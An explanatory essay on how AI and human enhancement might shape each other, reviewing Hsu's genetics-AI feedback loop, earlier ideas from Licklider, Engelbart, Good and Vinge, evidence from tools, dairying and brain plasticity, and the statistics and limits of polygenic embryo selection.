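# The co-evolution of human and machine intelligence: how enhanced people and advanced AI could shape each other

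## The argument for co-evolution and where it came from

The co-evolution of human and machine intelligence is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) and human ability will change each other as they advance. AI helps make people more capable, and more capable people build different AI. The physicist Stephen Hsu set out the idea in *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, a 2015 essay in the popular science magazine Nautilus. Hsu was vice-president for research at Michigan State University and a founder of the Cognitive Genomics Lab at BGI, the Chinese genomics institute, so he had a professional stake in the genetic part of the argument.

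His argument runs in five steps:

1. Designing AI strains human understanding. Deep neural networks, which are layered systems of simulated neurons that learn from examples, already beat people at a few narrow tasks in 2015, but the researchers who tuned them could not explain the structures that resulted.
2. Genetics will produce more able people. Embryo selection (choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation by their predicted traits) was already possible. Hsu expected germline editing to follow, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change.
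3. Those people will build better machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data.
4. Better machine learning will improve genetic prediction. Thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on cognitive ability, and picking them out of a very large set of genomes is itself a machine-learning problem, one on which Hsu worked.
5. Better prediction will lead to still more able people, and the loop repeats.

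Hsu concluded that nobody can forecast either technology well without considering the other. He answered "yes" to the question of whether AI or genetic modification would matter more in 2050, because looking at only one leaves out their interaction. In the world he described the loop creating, ordinary people would quickly lose their grasp of what was going on. Enhanced people would drive change for about a century, until machines perhaps overtook them. Machine minds, some alien and some partly human, would exist alongside them, and all these kinds of minds would work together, partly through links between brains.

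Hsu gave two reasons why people would keep up with machines, even though a programmer can alter software in an afternoon and a human generation takes decades. First, genomics would make biological change much faster than it has ever been. Second, ethical concerns would slow the development of machines, since rebooting a sentient being with memories is more serious than rebooting an operating system. The second reason is weak because it applies only once machines are sentient, or enough people believe they are, and it assumes that developers would then hold back.

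The first step of the argument also seems too strong. Hsu granted that a researcher might stumble on a design she did not understand, but he found it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper understanding. AI systems have improved enormously since 2015, even though the people who build them still largely don't understand how they work. So understanding has not been the hard limit he thought it was. It may still limit some kinds of progress, such as predicting what a system will do, and this supports a weaker version of the step.

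### Three meanings of co-evolution

Co-evolution here means that two parties each keep altering the conditions the other adapts to. This definition covers at least three quite different processes.

In biology, co-evolution usually means reciprocal natural selection. Fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them are a standard example. Trees that suit the wasps leave more offspring, as do wasps that suit the trees, so over many generations each species shapes the other. This requires heredity and differences in reproduction on both sides, and AI systems do not have offspring in this sense. People do undergo a related but one-sided process called gene-culture co-evolution, in which a human practice alters which genes natural selection favours, and the genetic change may then reinforce the practice.

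People and machines can adapt to each other through learning and culture, without genetic change. People develop skills and habits as they use a tool, toolmakers redesign the tool to suit those habits, and the people adjust again. This cycle can happen within a few years, and the same person can go through it several times.

Deliberate redesign is also different, because somebody chooses the change to get a particular result. An engineer who rewrites a learning algorithm is redesigning a machine, and a parent who selects an embryo for a predicted trait does something similar to a human lineage.

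Hsu's loop requires deliberately redesigning both people and machines. Natural selection plays no part in it and would be far too slow. But people and machines can also improve each other through learning. If an AI assistant makes a working researcher better at designing AI, this is already happening. The gains may be smaller than those Hsu had in mind, and they may disappear when the assistant is switched off. They would come much sooner, though, because they don't involve embryos or waiting for children to grow up. The older literature is mostly about gains of this kind.

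### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would form a partnership as close as that between the fig tree and its insect. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. He distinguished this partnership from existing machines that merely extended a human arm or eye, and from existing attempts at full automation that had fallen short and left people to do the rest. In a symbiosis, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

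His evidence that this would help was a log of his own working hours from 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of what he had counted as thinking time getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into a common form. His choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing degree on whether the clerical work was feasible. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate, but the log shows one way a machine can improve someone's thinking without changing their native ability.

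Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever, conceding that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would first do militarily significant thinking in 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Hsu similarly describes a century in which enhanced people drive change until machines perhaps surpass them.

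Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, gave a fuller account of how tools and people change together. He argued for improving the whole system of a trained person together with language, artifacts and methods, rather than the person or the machine alone. Skills in this system form a hierarchy, from simple ones such as making a pencil stroke to complex ones such as writing a memorandum, and a change at any level can spread up or down. Engelbart imagined a writing machine that could quickly copy passages from old drafts into new ones. It would speed up typing, but he thought it would change composition more, because a writer could put down thoughts in any order, rearrange them easily and so handle more complicated arguments.

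Engelbart also proposed that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, larger, less precise and more tiring. He then asked how commerce, government and careful reasoning would have developed in a civilisation that had only such pencils. The exercise makes the hypothesis vivid, but it only shows the effect on handwriting over a short time, not on the development of a culture. Engelbart offered the idea as something to study.

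Engelbart adopted the phrase "intelligence amplification", which he traced to W. Ross Ashby, to describe making the whole system, including the person, more intelligent. He stated that it implied no attempt to increase native human intelligence.

The word co-evolution appears later, in *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (Engelbart, 1992), which divides what augments people into a Tool System and a Human System and urges organisations to attend explicitly to the co-evolution of the two. Engelbart also described how improvement can compound. Suppose an organisation's ordinary work is A, its efforts to improve that work are B, and its efforts to get better at improving are C. Money spent on A gives a single boost. Money spent on B raises the rate at which A improves, and money spent on C raises the rate at which that rate increases. Engelbart used the word bootstrapping for feeding the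 products of B and C back into B and C. Hsu's loop is bootstrapping in this sense, and human biology is one of the things it improves.

Meanwhile, the statistician I. J. Good had described a loop that did not involve people. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993) quotes the full passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

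Good's loop is the main alternative to Hsu's. In both, intelligence improves the means of producing intelligence, but in Good's version machines make all the improvements after the first round. If Good's loop starts before there are enhanced people, their contribution to AI may come too late to matter.

Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification and thought they were very likely easier than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He did not want less AI research, and he expected results in either field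 to often be useful in the other. This resembles Hsu's loop in outline, but Vinge gave biological improvement only a single line and wrote mostly about networks, displays and teams of people with computers.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying people would be clearly safer than building machines, but he ended up unconvinced. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign. This challenges the assumption that power is safer with an enhanced human than with an AI.

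None of these four writers' arguments relied on improving native human ability. Engelbart explicitly set it aside, Licklider took human strengths and weaknesses as given, Good had people drop out of the process, and Vinge mentioned biological enhancement without building on it. Hsu added the idea that AI could help improve the designers' brains.

### What the terms measure

Cognitive enhancement is any method that makes people better at solving problems than they would otherwise be, including both Engelbart's tools and Hsu's genetics. Enhanced designers are AI researchers and engineers who are more capable because of such a method.

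Discussions of how much enhancement is possible usually focus on IQ. An IQ test compares a person's performance on a range of mental tasks, such as reasoning, vocabulary and memory, with that of other people of the same age. Test designers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 44 scores above 130 and one in 740 above 145.

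An IQ score gives a position within a population, not an amount of intelligence, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70. Too few people score at the far end of the scale to calibrate it there, so Hsu's talk of IQs above 1,000 has no clear meaning as a test result, whatever it conveys about genetic potential. On average, IQ predicts success in school and in many jobs, though imperfectly. It does not measure creativity, persistence, expertise or judgement, and it does not show whether somebody is honest or cares about other people.

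Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, so a forecast means little without its definition. Hsu cited a poll in which experts expected human-level machines around 2050, and he suspected they were overconfident. In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

AI researchers often distinguish capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, from alignment research, which tries to make them reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. Good's condition that the machine be docile was an early statement of the alignment problem. The two kinds of research overlap, since a system that misunderstands instructions is both less useful and less safe. But an enhanced designer could speed up either one, or one much more than the other.

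### The links that must hold

A feedback loop does not necessarily grow without limit. Suppose that each unit of improvement in the designers leads to *g* further units after one full turn of the loop. The total after many turns is 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 1 and grows without limit if *g* is 1 or more. If *g* is one half, for example, the total approaches twice the original improvement. Hsu did not estimate a number like this, and its value depends on every step in the loop.

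AI might enhance people by improving genetic prediction, by assisting them at work, or through brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals between a brain and a computer. It might also make people less capable, since those who hand a mental task to a tool (psychologists call this cognitive offloading) may lose the ability to do it themselves.

Enhanced people would change AI only if they worked on it and human ability were one of the things holding it back. If computer chips, data or money were the main limits on progress, cleverer designers would make less difference.

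Enhanced designers could make AI safer, or they could just make it more powerful sooner. A higher IQ does not determine which of these they would want.

Hsu's genetic loop may also be too slow. An embryo selected today will not be a working researcher for more than twenty years, and each cycle of the loop takes that long, while an AI assistant can change a researcher's output this week.

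## What earlier tools did to human genes, brains and skills

Nobody has run Hsu's loop, but people have been adapting to their own tools for around three million years, and some of those adaptations left traces in fossils, DNA or brain scans. These traces give rough speeds for the different kinds of change and help show whether a loop formed at all. If a tool changes the people who use it but they never go on to make a better tool, that isn't co-evolution.

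### Stone tools and cooking

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya, and are about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews how such tools may have changed the bodies of hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives. The mechanism is gene-culture co-evolution. If a group starts cutting up carcasses with sharp flakes, members whose hands happen to do this slightly better eat more and leave more children, so better hands become more common. A population with better hands gets more out of its tools, relies on them more heavily and can manage more demanding designs, which makes good hands even more valuable.

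Hands provide some of the best evidence for this. In experiments, people with a strong precision grip and longer fingers use stone flakes more efficiently. One of the few surviving hand bones of *Homo erectus*, about 1.42 million years old, has a small projection that stops the joint at its base from bending too far back or partly dislocating. That would have helped someone working with heavy handaxes, which first appear about 1.75 million years ago. Key calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the projection could have made handaxes practical, or handaxes could have favoured people who had the projection. There are too few fossils to tell which came first.

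Teeth also shrank in the line leading to *Homo*. Food that has been cut and pounded needs less chewing, so hominins with tools could get by with smaller teeth. Smaller teeth may then have left them little choice but to keep preparing their food. These changes took at least hundreds of thousands of years, and Key is open about how much of the account is conjecture. Without DNA from that far back, nobody can check which genes changed or when.

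In *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking*, Stout, Hecht and colleagues (2015) trained modern volunteers in two ancient toolmaking methods: Oldowan, which knocks simple flakes off a stone, and Acheulean, which shapes the stone into a handaxe. During brain scans, the volunteers judged what a planned blow to a half-finished tool would do and whether it was a sensible move. The task changed activity in the dorsal prefrontal cortex, a region that helps with planning. Volunteers who judged strategy well were also better at making handaxes, but not at making simple flakes, which suggests that handaxes demand more planning. But a study of modern brains can't show that handaxes caused the ability to plan to evolve.

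In *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making* (2023), Hecht, Pargeter and colleagues looked for a much faster kind of feedback. They gave 17 people up to 80 hours of lessons in making handaxes, gave 16 controls none, and scanned both groups' brains before, during and after the training. The standard measure of white matter, the brain's wiring, showed no change in the trained group as a whole. A second analysis, which separates crossing fibres, found a change in a pathway between the right parietal and frontal lobes. People with more than ten years' experience of crafts such as carpentry made better handaxes at their first attempt, and this pathway changed more in them during the lessons.

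Hecht and colleagues propose that "skill begets skill", meaning that learning one craft changes the brain in ways that make the next one easier to learn. If they are right, tools and brains can shape each other without genetic change. The evidence is thin. Only six of the trained volunteers had that much craft experience, those six may have taken up crafts because they were already good at them, and seven people dropped out before the last scan. Hecht and colleagues call the application to human evolution speculative.

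The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks cooking was the most important influence on human evolution. *The discovery of fire by humans* describes his argument that hominins in open country could not live on fruit and leaves all year, the way forest apes do, and needed more meat and starchy roots. These are hard to digest raw, and cooking makes them much more digestible. Wrangham and his colleagues think cooking began with *Homo erectus* about 1.7 million years ago, when teeth shrank and a modern body plan appeared. The anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler had argued that a richer diet allowed a smaller gut, which freed energy for a larger brain. Hominins with larger brains could then find and prepare still better food, which would create a feedback loop.

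The dates are a serious problem for the idea that cooking drove brain growth. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* puts the earliest traces of fire at roughly a million years ago, with no clear link to cooking. Key allows for possible fire use as early as 1.5 million years ago but regards it as certain only by 780,000 years ago. Brains had started growing long before any of these dates. Keeping a fire going also takes planning, which *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* argues would have been hard for a hominin whose brain was barely larger for its body than an ape's. Bigger brains may therefore have been needed before cooking was possible. Cooking isn't needed to explain smaller teeth either. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* argues that cutting up food with stone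 tools and eating soft fat would also have reduced chewing.

Old fires leave poor traces, so people may have been cooking well before the oldest evidence of it. Still, cooking seems more likely to have reinforced changes already under way than to have started them.

### Dairying and the speed of selection

Dairying is a better test, because it began recently enough for DNA from the time to survive. Lactase is the enzyme that digests lactose, the sugar in milk. Most people, like other mammals, largely stop making it in childhood, but some have a genetic variant that keeps production going into adulthood, a trait called lactase persistence. The variant became common only after dairying began. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that it was very rare or absent among the early farmers of central Europe.

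A short calculation shows how quickly genes can follow. In the simplest model of selection, each copy of a variant gives its carrier the same proportional advantage *s* in every generation. If *p* is the variant's share of all copies of the gene, then the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) grow by a factor of about e^*s* per generation. Going from 1 per cent to 50 per cent means going from odds of 1/99 to odds of 1, which is a 99-fold increase. The number of generations is therefore

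*t* = ln(99)/*s*

With a 5 per cent advantage, this comes to 4.6/0.05, or about 92 generations. At 25 years a generation, that is roughly 2,300 years.

Five per cent is a large advantage. In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, Evershed and colleagues (2022) used ancient DNA to estimate selection on the main Eurasian variant at 1.1 to 1.7 per cent per 28-year generation across all their samples. At those rates, the same formula gives about 270 to 420 generations, or 7,600 to 11,700 years. Selection may have been much faster in some places, as the estimate for the British Isles was 1 to 6.3 per cent, but the ancient samples from the British Isles contained only nine copies of the variant.

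Evershed and colleagues tested biologists' earlier explanation for the spread of the gene variant that lets adults digest milk. In that explanation, people with the variant got more nutrition from milk, so they kept more animals and drank more milk, which made the variant even more useful. The study used about 7,000 fat residues from pottery at more than 550 sites and DNA from nearly 1,800 prehistoric people. It found that milk use was widespread in Europe from the start of farming, when almost nobody had the variant. The amount of milk people used in a given place and period explained the variant's rise no better than assuming that selection was the same across all places and periods.

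The modern evidence doesn't fit the loop either. Evershed and colleagues studied British volunteers in the UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 people, and found that 92 per cent of those without the variant still drank ordinary milk. The variant had no meaningful effect on how long people lived or how many children they had.

Evershed and colleagues suggest that milk was mainly dangerous to people who were already starving or ill. Diarrhoea from undigested lactose is a nuisance to a healthy adult, but it can kill someone who is starving and worsen the fluid loss from an infection. To test this, they used swings in population size as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for disease. The DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density. These measures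 are indirect, and other things could vary along with them. *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection* (Curtis, 2023) proposes instead that people with the variant get more calories from the same milk. If so, selection should have been stronger where people used more milk, but Evershed and colleagues didn't find that.

So milk was probably necessary for the variant to spread, but it did not determine how fast it spread. Migration also affected how common the variant became. In South Asia, the share of a group's ancestry that comes from Eurasian steppe herders accounts for almost all the variation between groups in how common the variant is, according to *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*.

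The genetic change seems to have had little effect on dairying. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, notes that dairying is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where lactose tolerance has never been common. Making yoghurt or cheese removes much of the lactose, so a technique that one person can teach another in an afternoon achieves much of what the variant took thousands of years to do. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* infers that selection on the variant was strong until about 100 generations ago and then weakened.

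Farming has had unintended genetic effects unrelated to skill at farming. When farmers in parts of West Africa cleared forest for crops, mosquitoes multiplied, and selection then favoured the sickle-cell variant, which protects against malaria.

### Brains within a lifetime

Reading became widespread only in the past few hundred years. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) conclude in *The reading brain* that the brain circuits people read with cannot have evolved for reading, so each reader has to adapt circuits that evolved for something else.

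Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults while they looked at writing and pictures and listened to speech. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 in childhood. In better readers, a patch on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responded more strongly to writing and slightly less to faces, which may reflect a small trade-off. Readers also responded more strongly to pictures in general and to the sounds of speech. Most of these changes occurred even in people who had learned to read as adults, according to the paper's abstract, which Bownds (2010) reprinted in *How reading rewires the brain*.

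Comparing adults who can read with adults who never learned can't isolate the effect of reading, because the two groups usually also differ in schooling and income. It is better to follow the same people as they learn. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017) did this in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, which followed illiterate women in northern India through six months of Hindi reading lessons. By the end, the women read about as well as a first-grader, and the communication between their visual cortex and deeper parts of the visual system had changed.

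Literacy did lead to better tools. People who can read can use methods worked out by people who died long ago, and most of the technology of the past few centuries depended on this. These gains came through what people wrote down, and it is hard to attribute them to the changes in their brains. A child of literate parents still has to learn every letter from scratch.

London taxi drivers are the best-known case of an adult brain adapting to a demanding skill. To get a licence, they must memorise about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross, which usually takes three to four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 trainees at the start and later rescanned 39 who had qualified, 20 who hadn't, and 31 controls. At the start, the groups did not differ in memory, IQ or brain structure. By the end,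 the back part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, had grown only in those who qualified.

But the newly qualified drivers were worse than controls at redrawing a complicated figure half an hour after seeing it. The study can't fully separate training from talent, because trainees who qualified had studied for about 35 hours a week and the others for about 17. Woollett and Maguire also accept that those who qualified may have been genetically predisposed to this kind of change. Earlier work on retired drivers hints that the effects fade when people stop using the skill.

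If memorising a city enlarges part of the hippocampus, relying on satellite navigation might have the opposite effect. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments and found that those with more lifetime GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more in the meantime.

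Thirteen people is a very small sample, and the wider evidence is weak. In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) combined the available studies and found that heavier users knew their surroundings less well and had a poorer sense of direction, but were only slightly worse at getting to places. They rated 69 per cent of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias. The associations were very weak, as PsyPost reported, and people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. Navigation systems could plausibly erode navigation skills, but nobody has shown that the effect is large.

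### Skills and culture

Teachers had the same worry about calculators in the 1970s, and researchers have studied it more thoroughly because trials are easy to run in classrooms. Hembree and Dessart's 1986 review concluded that using calculators in lessons generally did not harm pupils' pencil-and-paper calculation, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) combined 53 studies. The version she later published reported that pupils' calculation and problem-solving improved when calculators were used in both teaching and tests.

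That last condition matters because a pupil who does better with a calculator is part of a more capable system, in Engelbart's sense, but isn't necessarily better at mathematics without it. The trials mostly suggest that pupils who learn with a calculator alongside ordinary teaching don't usually lose the underlying skill. They provide little evidence about pupils who never learn the skill at all. There is also no sign that using calculators made people better at designing them.

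Average IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend that psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Two large meta-analyses put the rise at about three points a decade, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. At that rate a population gains 15 points, or one standard deviation, in fifty years. Natural selection is too slow to explain this. Fifty years is about two generations, and in that time a gene variant with a 5 per cent reproductive advantage would rise in frequency from 1 per cent to only 1.1 per cent. The causes must have been mostly environmental.

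Researchers have proposed many causes for the rise in IQ scores, including better nutrition, more schooling, smaller families, less lead, fewer infections, greater familiarity with tests and more exposure to technology. These changed at the same time in most rich countries, so their effects are very hard to separate, and nobody has established how much technology contributed. The rise has also stalled or reversed in several countries. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* reports that Danish scores peaked in the early 1990s and then began to fall. Danes had more technology every year, so exposure to technology is not enough to keep scores rising.

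It isn't certain that people became more intelligent in a general sense either. *To g or Not to g* examined the scores of 1,187 children on tests from 1957 to 1999 and found that gains differed a great deal between subtests and were not strictly proportional to how well each subtest measures general ability. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between subtests weakened. People may have become better at some kinds of abstract puzzle without improving equally at everything else. This is a reason to be cautious about treating higher test scores as evidence that a tool has raised intelligence.

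In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people do so well because they copy each other, keep what works and add small improvements. Over generations, this process, which he calls cumulative culture, gives a group techniques that no member could have invented. Well-equipped European explorers starved where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked the local know-how. On Henrich's account, the number of people who exchange ideas matters as much as how bright they are. His best-known example is Tasmania, where he argues that people lost some of their more complex tools after rising seas cut them off from the mainland, though other researchers dispute this explanation.

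Cumulative culture is the strongest case of feedback in the record. Better tools support larger and better-connected populations, which produce better tools. Key cites evidence from stone tools that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. It does not require people's native ability to rise, which is a difficulty for the genetic half of Hsu's argument. Tools have improved greatly over the past few thousand years, far too fast for genetic change in their makers to have been the main cause.

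### Where the comparison with AI fails

The history supports the claim that tools change people, through several channels and at very different speeds. Lessons can alter a brain in months, average test scores can move by one standard deviation in half a century, and a useful genetic variant takes thousands of years to spread. The changes that helped people make better tools have been mostly cultural. This favours the version of co-evolution in which people and machines improve each other through learning. It doesn't rule out Hsu's version, because nobody in these examples tried to redesign human biology.

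The history of earlier tools is a much worse guide to how machines will change. A handaxe cuts no better after a thousand people have used it. Any lesson from using it has to be learned by a person, who can then apply it to the next handaxe. Domestic animals are a partial exception. Herders bred cows that gave more milk, so dairying changed both people and cows, but a person still had to choose which cows to breed. Navigation apps that estimate traffic from their users' phones learn from people in a limited way. AI systems learn from people on a far larger scale, because developers train them on what people write and on how people rate their answers.

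The old tools also stayed the same long enough for people to adapt to them. Lower Palaeolithic stone technologies lasted more than two million years, according to *The Manipulative Complexity of Lower Paleolithic Stone Toolmaking*. A taxi driver who spends four years learning London can rely on most of the streets still being there, but someone who spends that long mastering an AI assistant will have seen it replaced several times.

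Calculators and navigation systems each took over a narrow task and left the user to decide what to calculate or where to go. AI assistants can take over some of those decisions too, so the fairly reassuring classroom results on calculators may not apply to them. Some early studies of people who work with AI report a loss of skill. Go players, who have changed how they play since programs began to beat them, are probably a closer parallel to people who use AI than pupils with calculators are.

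The most important difference is that no earlier tool could design its successor, so every improvement in the record depended on a human mind. Good's loop, in which machines design better machines without human help, has no precedent in this history. That is very weak evidence that people will always be part of the process, since neither a handaxe nor a calculator could have started such a loop.

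## How machine learning could raise human ability through genetics

Hsu expected machine learning to help people have more able children, which no earlier tool had done. The method starts with DNA and test scores from hundreds of thousands of people. A statistical program estimates how much each of many genetic variants tends to raise or lower the scores. Adding up those estimates gives a prediction for someone who has never taken a test, or for an embryo. Embryo selection and germline editing for intelligence would both depend on such predictions. Companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence, but nobody is known to have tried germline editing for that purpose.

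Hsu has a commercial as well as a professional interest in this. He co-founded Genomic Prediction, which tests embryos for prospective parents (Live Science, *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*).

### From genomes to polygenic scores

The human genome is about three billion letters long, and two people differ at roughly one letter in a thousand. A cheap chip can read several hundred thousand markers, the places where people commonly differ. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers check for each marker whether people with one version score higher on average than people with the other. Because they run about a million checks, they accept a result only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 20 million tries.

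A polygenic score adds up the results:

score = *g*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*x*₂ + *g*₃*x*₃ + …

Here *g* is the number of copies of a variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and *x* is the estimated effect of each copy. Researchers then test the score on people whose data they did not use to build it. They usually report the share of the trait's variation that the score accounts for. The square root of that share is the correlation *r* between score and trait, so a score that accounts for 4 per cent of the variation has an *r* of 0.2.

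Heritability limits how accurately a genetic score can predict a trait. It is the share of the trait's variation within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, puts the heritability of cognitive ability at 50 to 80 per cent, based on twin and adoption studies. He adds that it can be much lower among people who grow up in poverty or without schooling.

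Most of the markers in a score probably don't affect the trait themselves. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so a marker with no effect can still predict a trait because it is usually inherited with a nearby variant that does affect it. Such markers are good enough for choosing between embryos, but they are a serious problem for editing, because changing a marker that has no effect would not change the trait.

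### The prediction about a million genomes

Checking markers one at a time misses many small effects. Estimating all the effects together is better, but ordinary regression needs more people than markers. Hsu's answer was compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing that applies when most of the unknown effects are zero. The program looks for the list of effects *x* that minimises

‖*y* − *Ax*‖² + *λ*(|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + …)

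where *y* holds everybody's test scores and *A* holds their genotypes. The first term measures how badly the predictions fit. The second is a penalty on every effect the program uses, and it pushes most of them to exactly zero. The theory shows that the number of people required grows in proportion to the number of real effects, and only very slowly with the number of markers.

In *Applying compressed sensing to genome-wide association studies* (2013), Vattikuti, Lee, Hsu and colleagues tested compressed sensing on real genotypes from 12,464 people and simulated traits. When genes completely determined a trait, the method went abruptly from finding few of the right markers to finding all of them as the sample grew. When genes accounted for only half of the variation, which is more realistic, the improvement was gradual, and finding every marker took about thirty times as many people as there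 were markers with real effects.

Hsu estimated that about 10,000 variants affect cognitive ability and allowed a hundred people for each, or a million in total. In his Nautilus essay he predicted a sudden improvement at about that number, within roughly a decade. The 2014 paper describes the score he hoped for, which would capture 60 or 70 per cent of the variation and usually be accurate to within about 8 IQ points. But work he had already co-authored showed a smoother curve, which was a reason to doubt that the improvement would be sudden.

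Hsu was largely right about height. In 2018, he and his colleagues used this kind of method on nearly half a million people in the UK Biobank and explained about 40 per cent of the variation. In 2022, Loic Yengo and colleagues published a study of 5.4 million people that found about 12,000 variants, which also explained about 40 per cent in people of European ancestry. Hsu's guess of 10,000 was close, even though the noise in his calculation had been larger than the signal.

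Cognitive ability has turned out to be much harder to predict. By 2019, studies of about 300,000 people had produced genetic scores that explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in intelligence. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) studied educational attainment, usually measured as years of schooling, in three million people, three times Hsu's sample. Their score explained 12 to 16 per cent of the variation, far less than 60 per cent.

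This isn't quite a fair test, because schooling depends on many things besides ability, and the intelligence studies behind these scores included well under a million people. Height is also easy to measure accurately, whereas many UK Biobank volunteers took only a two-minute intelligence test with 13 questions. A study of a million people who had taken thorough IQ tests might come closer to what Hsu predicted. But the decade he allowed has passed, and the improvement he expected for cognitive ability has not appeared in public research.

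### Siblings and other populations

A polygenic score that predicts differences between strangers can still be of little use for choosing between a couple's embryos, because the embryos are siblings. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that a score partly reflects a person's ancestry and their parents' genes, and therefore the home those parents provide. Siblings have the same ancestry and parents, so this information can't distinguish them.

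In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev reports that the current genetic score for education explains 3.3 per cent of the variation when used to choose between embryos, compared with 12 to 16 per cent among unrelated people. His figure for IQ is 4.9 per cent. He also reports that, in UK Biobank families, the effects of genetic variants on a person's own cognitive ability had a correlation of about −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. Gusev takes this as a sign that the studies contain confounding nobody yet understands, rather than as evidence that genes work in opposite directions in parents and children.

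Scores also work less well in populations unlike the one that supplied the data. The variants from the 2022 height study explained only about 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in height among people of non-European ancestry. One reason is that a marker and the variant that affects the trait aren't inherited together equally often in every population. Scores may also be less accurate for a later generation. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* notes that the link between a score and a trait can change with the environment, and today's embryos will grow up in a different environment from the adults in the studies.

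### What choosing an embryo gains

The average gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo, compared with picking one at random, is

gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × SD among siblings

The term *i*(*n*) is how far above the mean the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve falls on average, in standard deviations (SDs). It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. IQ has an SD of 15 in the population, but it varies less among siblings. If siblings' scores correlate at 0.5, the SD among them is 15 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 10.6 points.

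Assuming *r* is 0.2, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives an average gain of 1.54 × 0.2 × 10.6, or 3.3 points. Assuming *r* is 0.4, the gain is 6.5 points. The best estimate from someone who isn't selling a test is probably Gusev's, which is that scores explain 4.9 per cent of the variance. That makes *r* about 0.22 and the gain about 3.6 points, but the estimate rests on studies from 2022 and may be out of date. He estimates that even an ideal score of the present kind would explain only 14 per cent, for a gain of about 6 points.

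Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, because *i*(*n*) grows slowly. Better prediction matters more than extra embryos, but the gain rises with the square root of the variation explained, so a score has to explain four times as much variation to double the gain.

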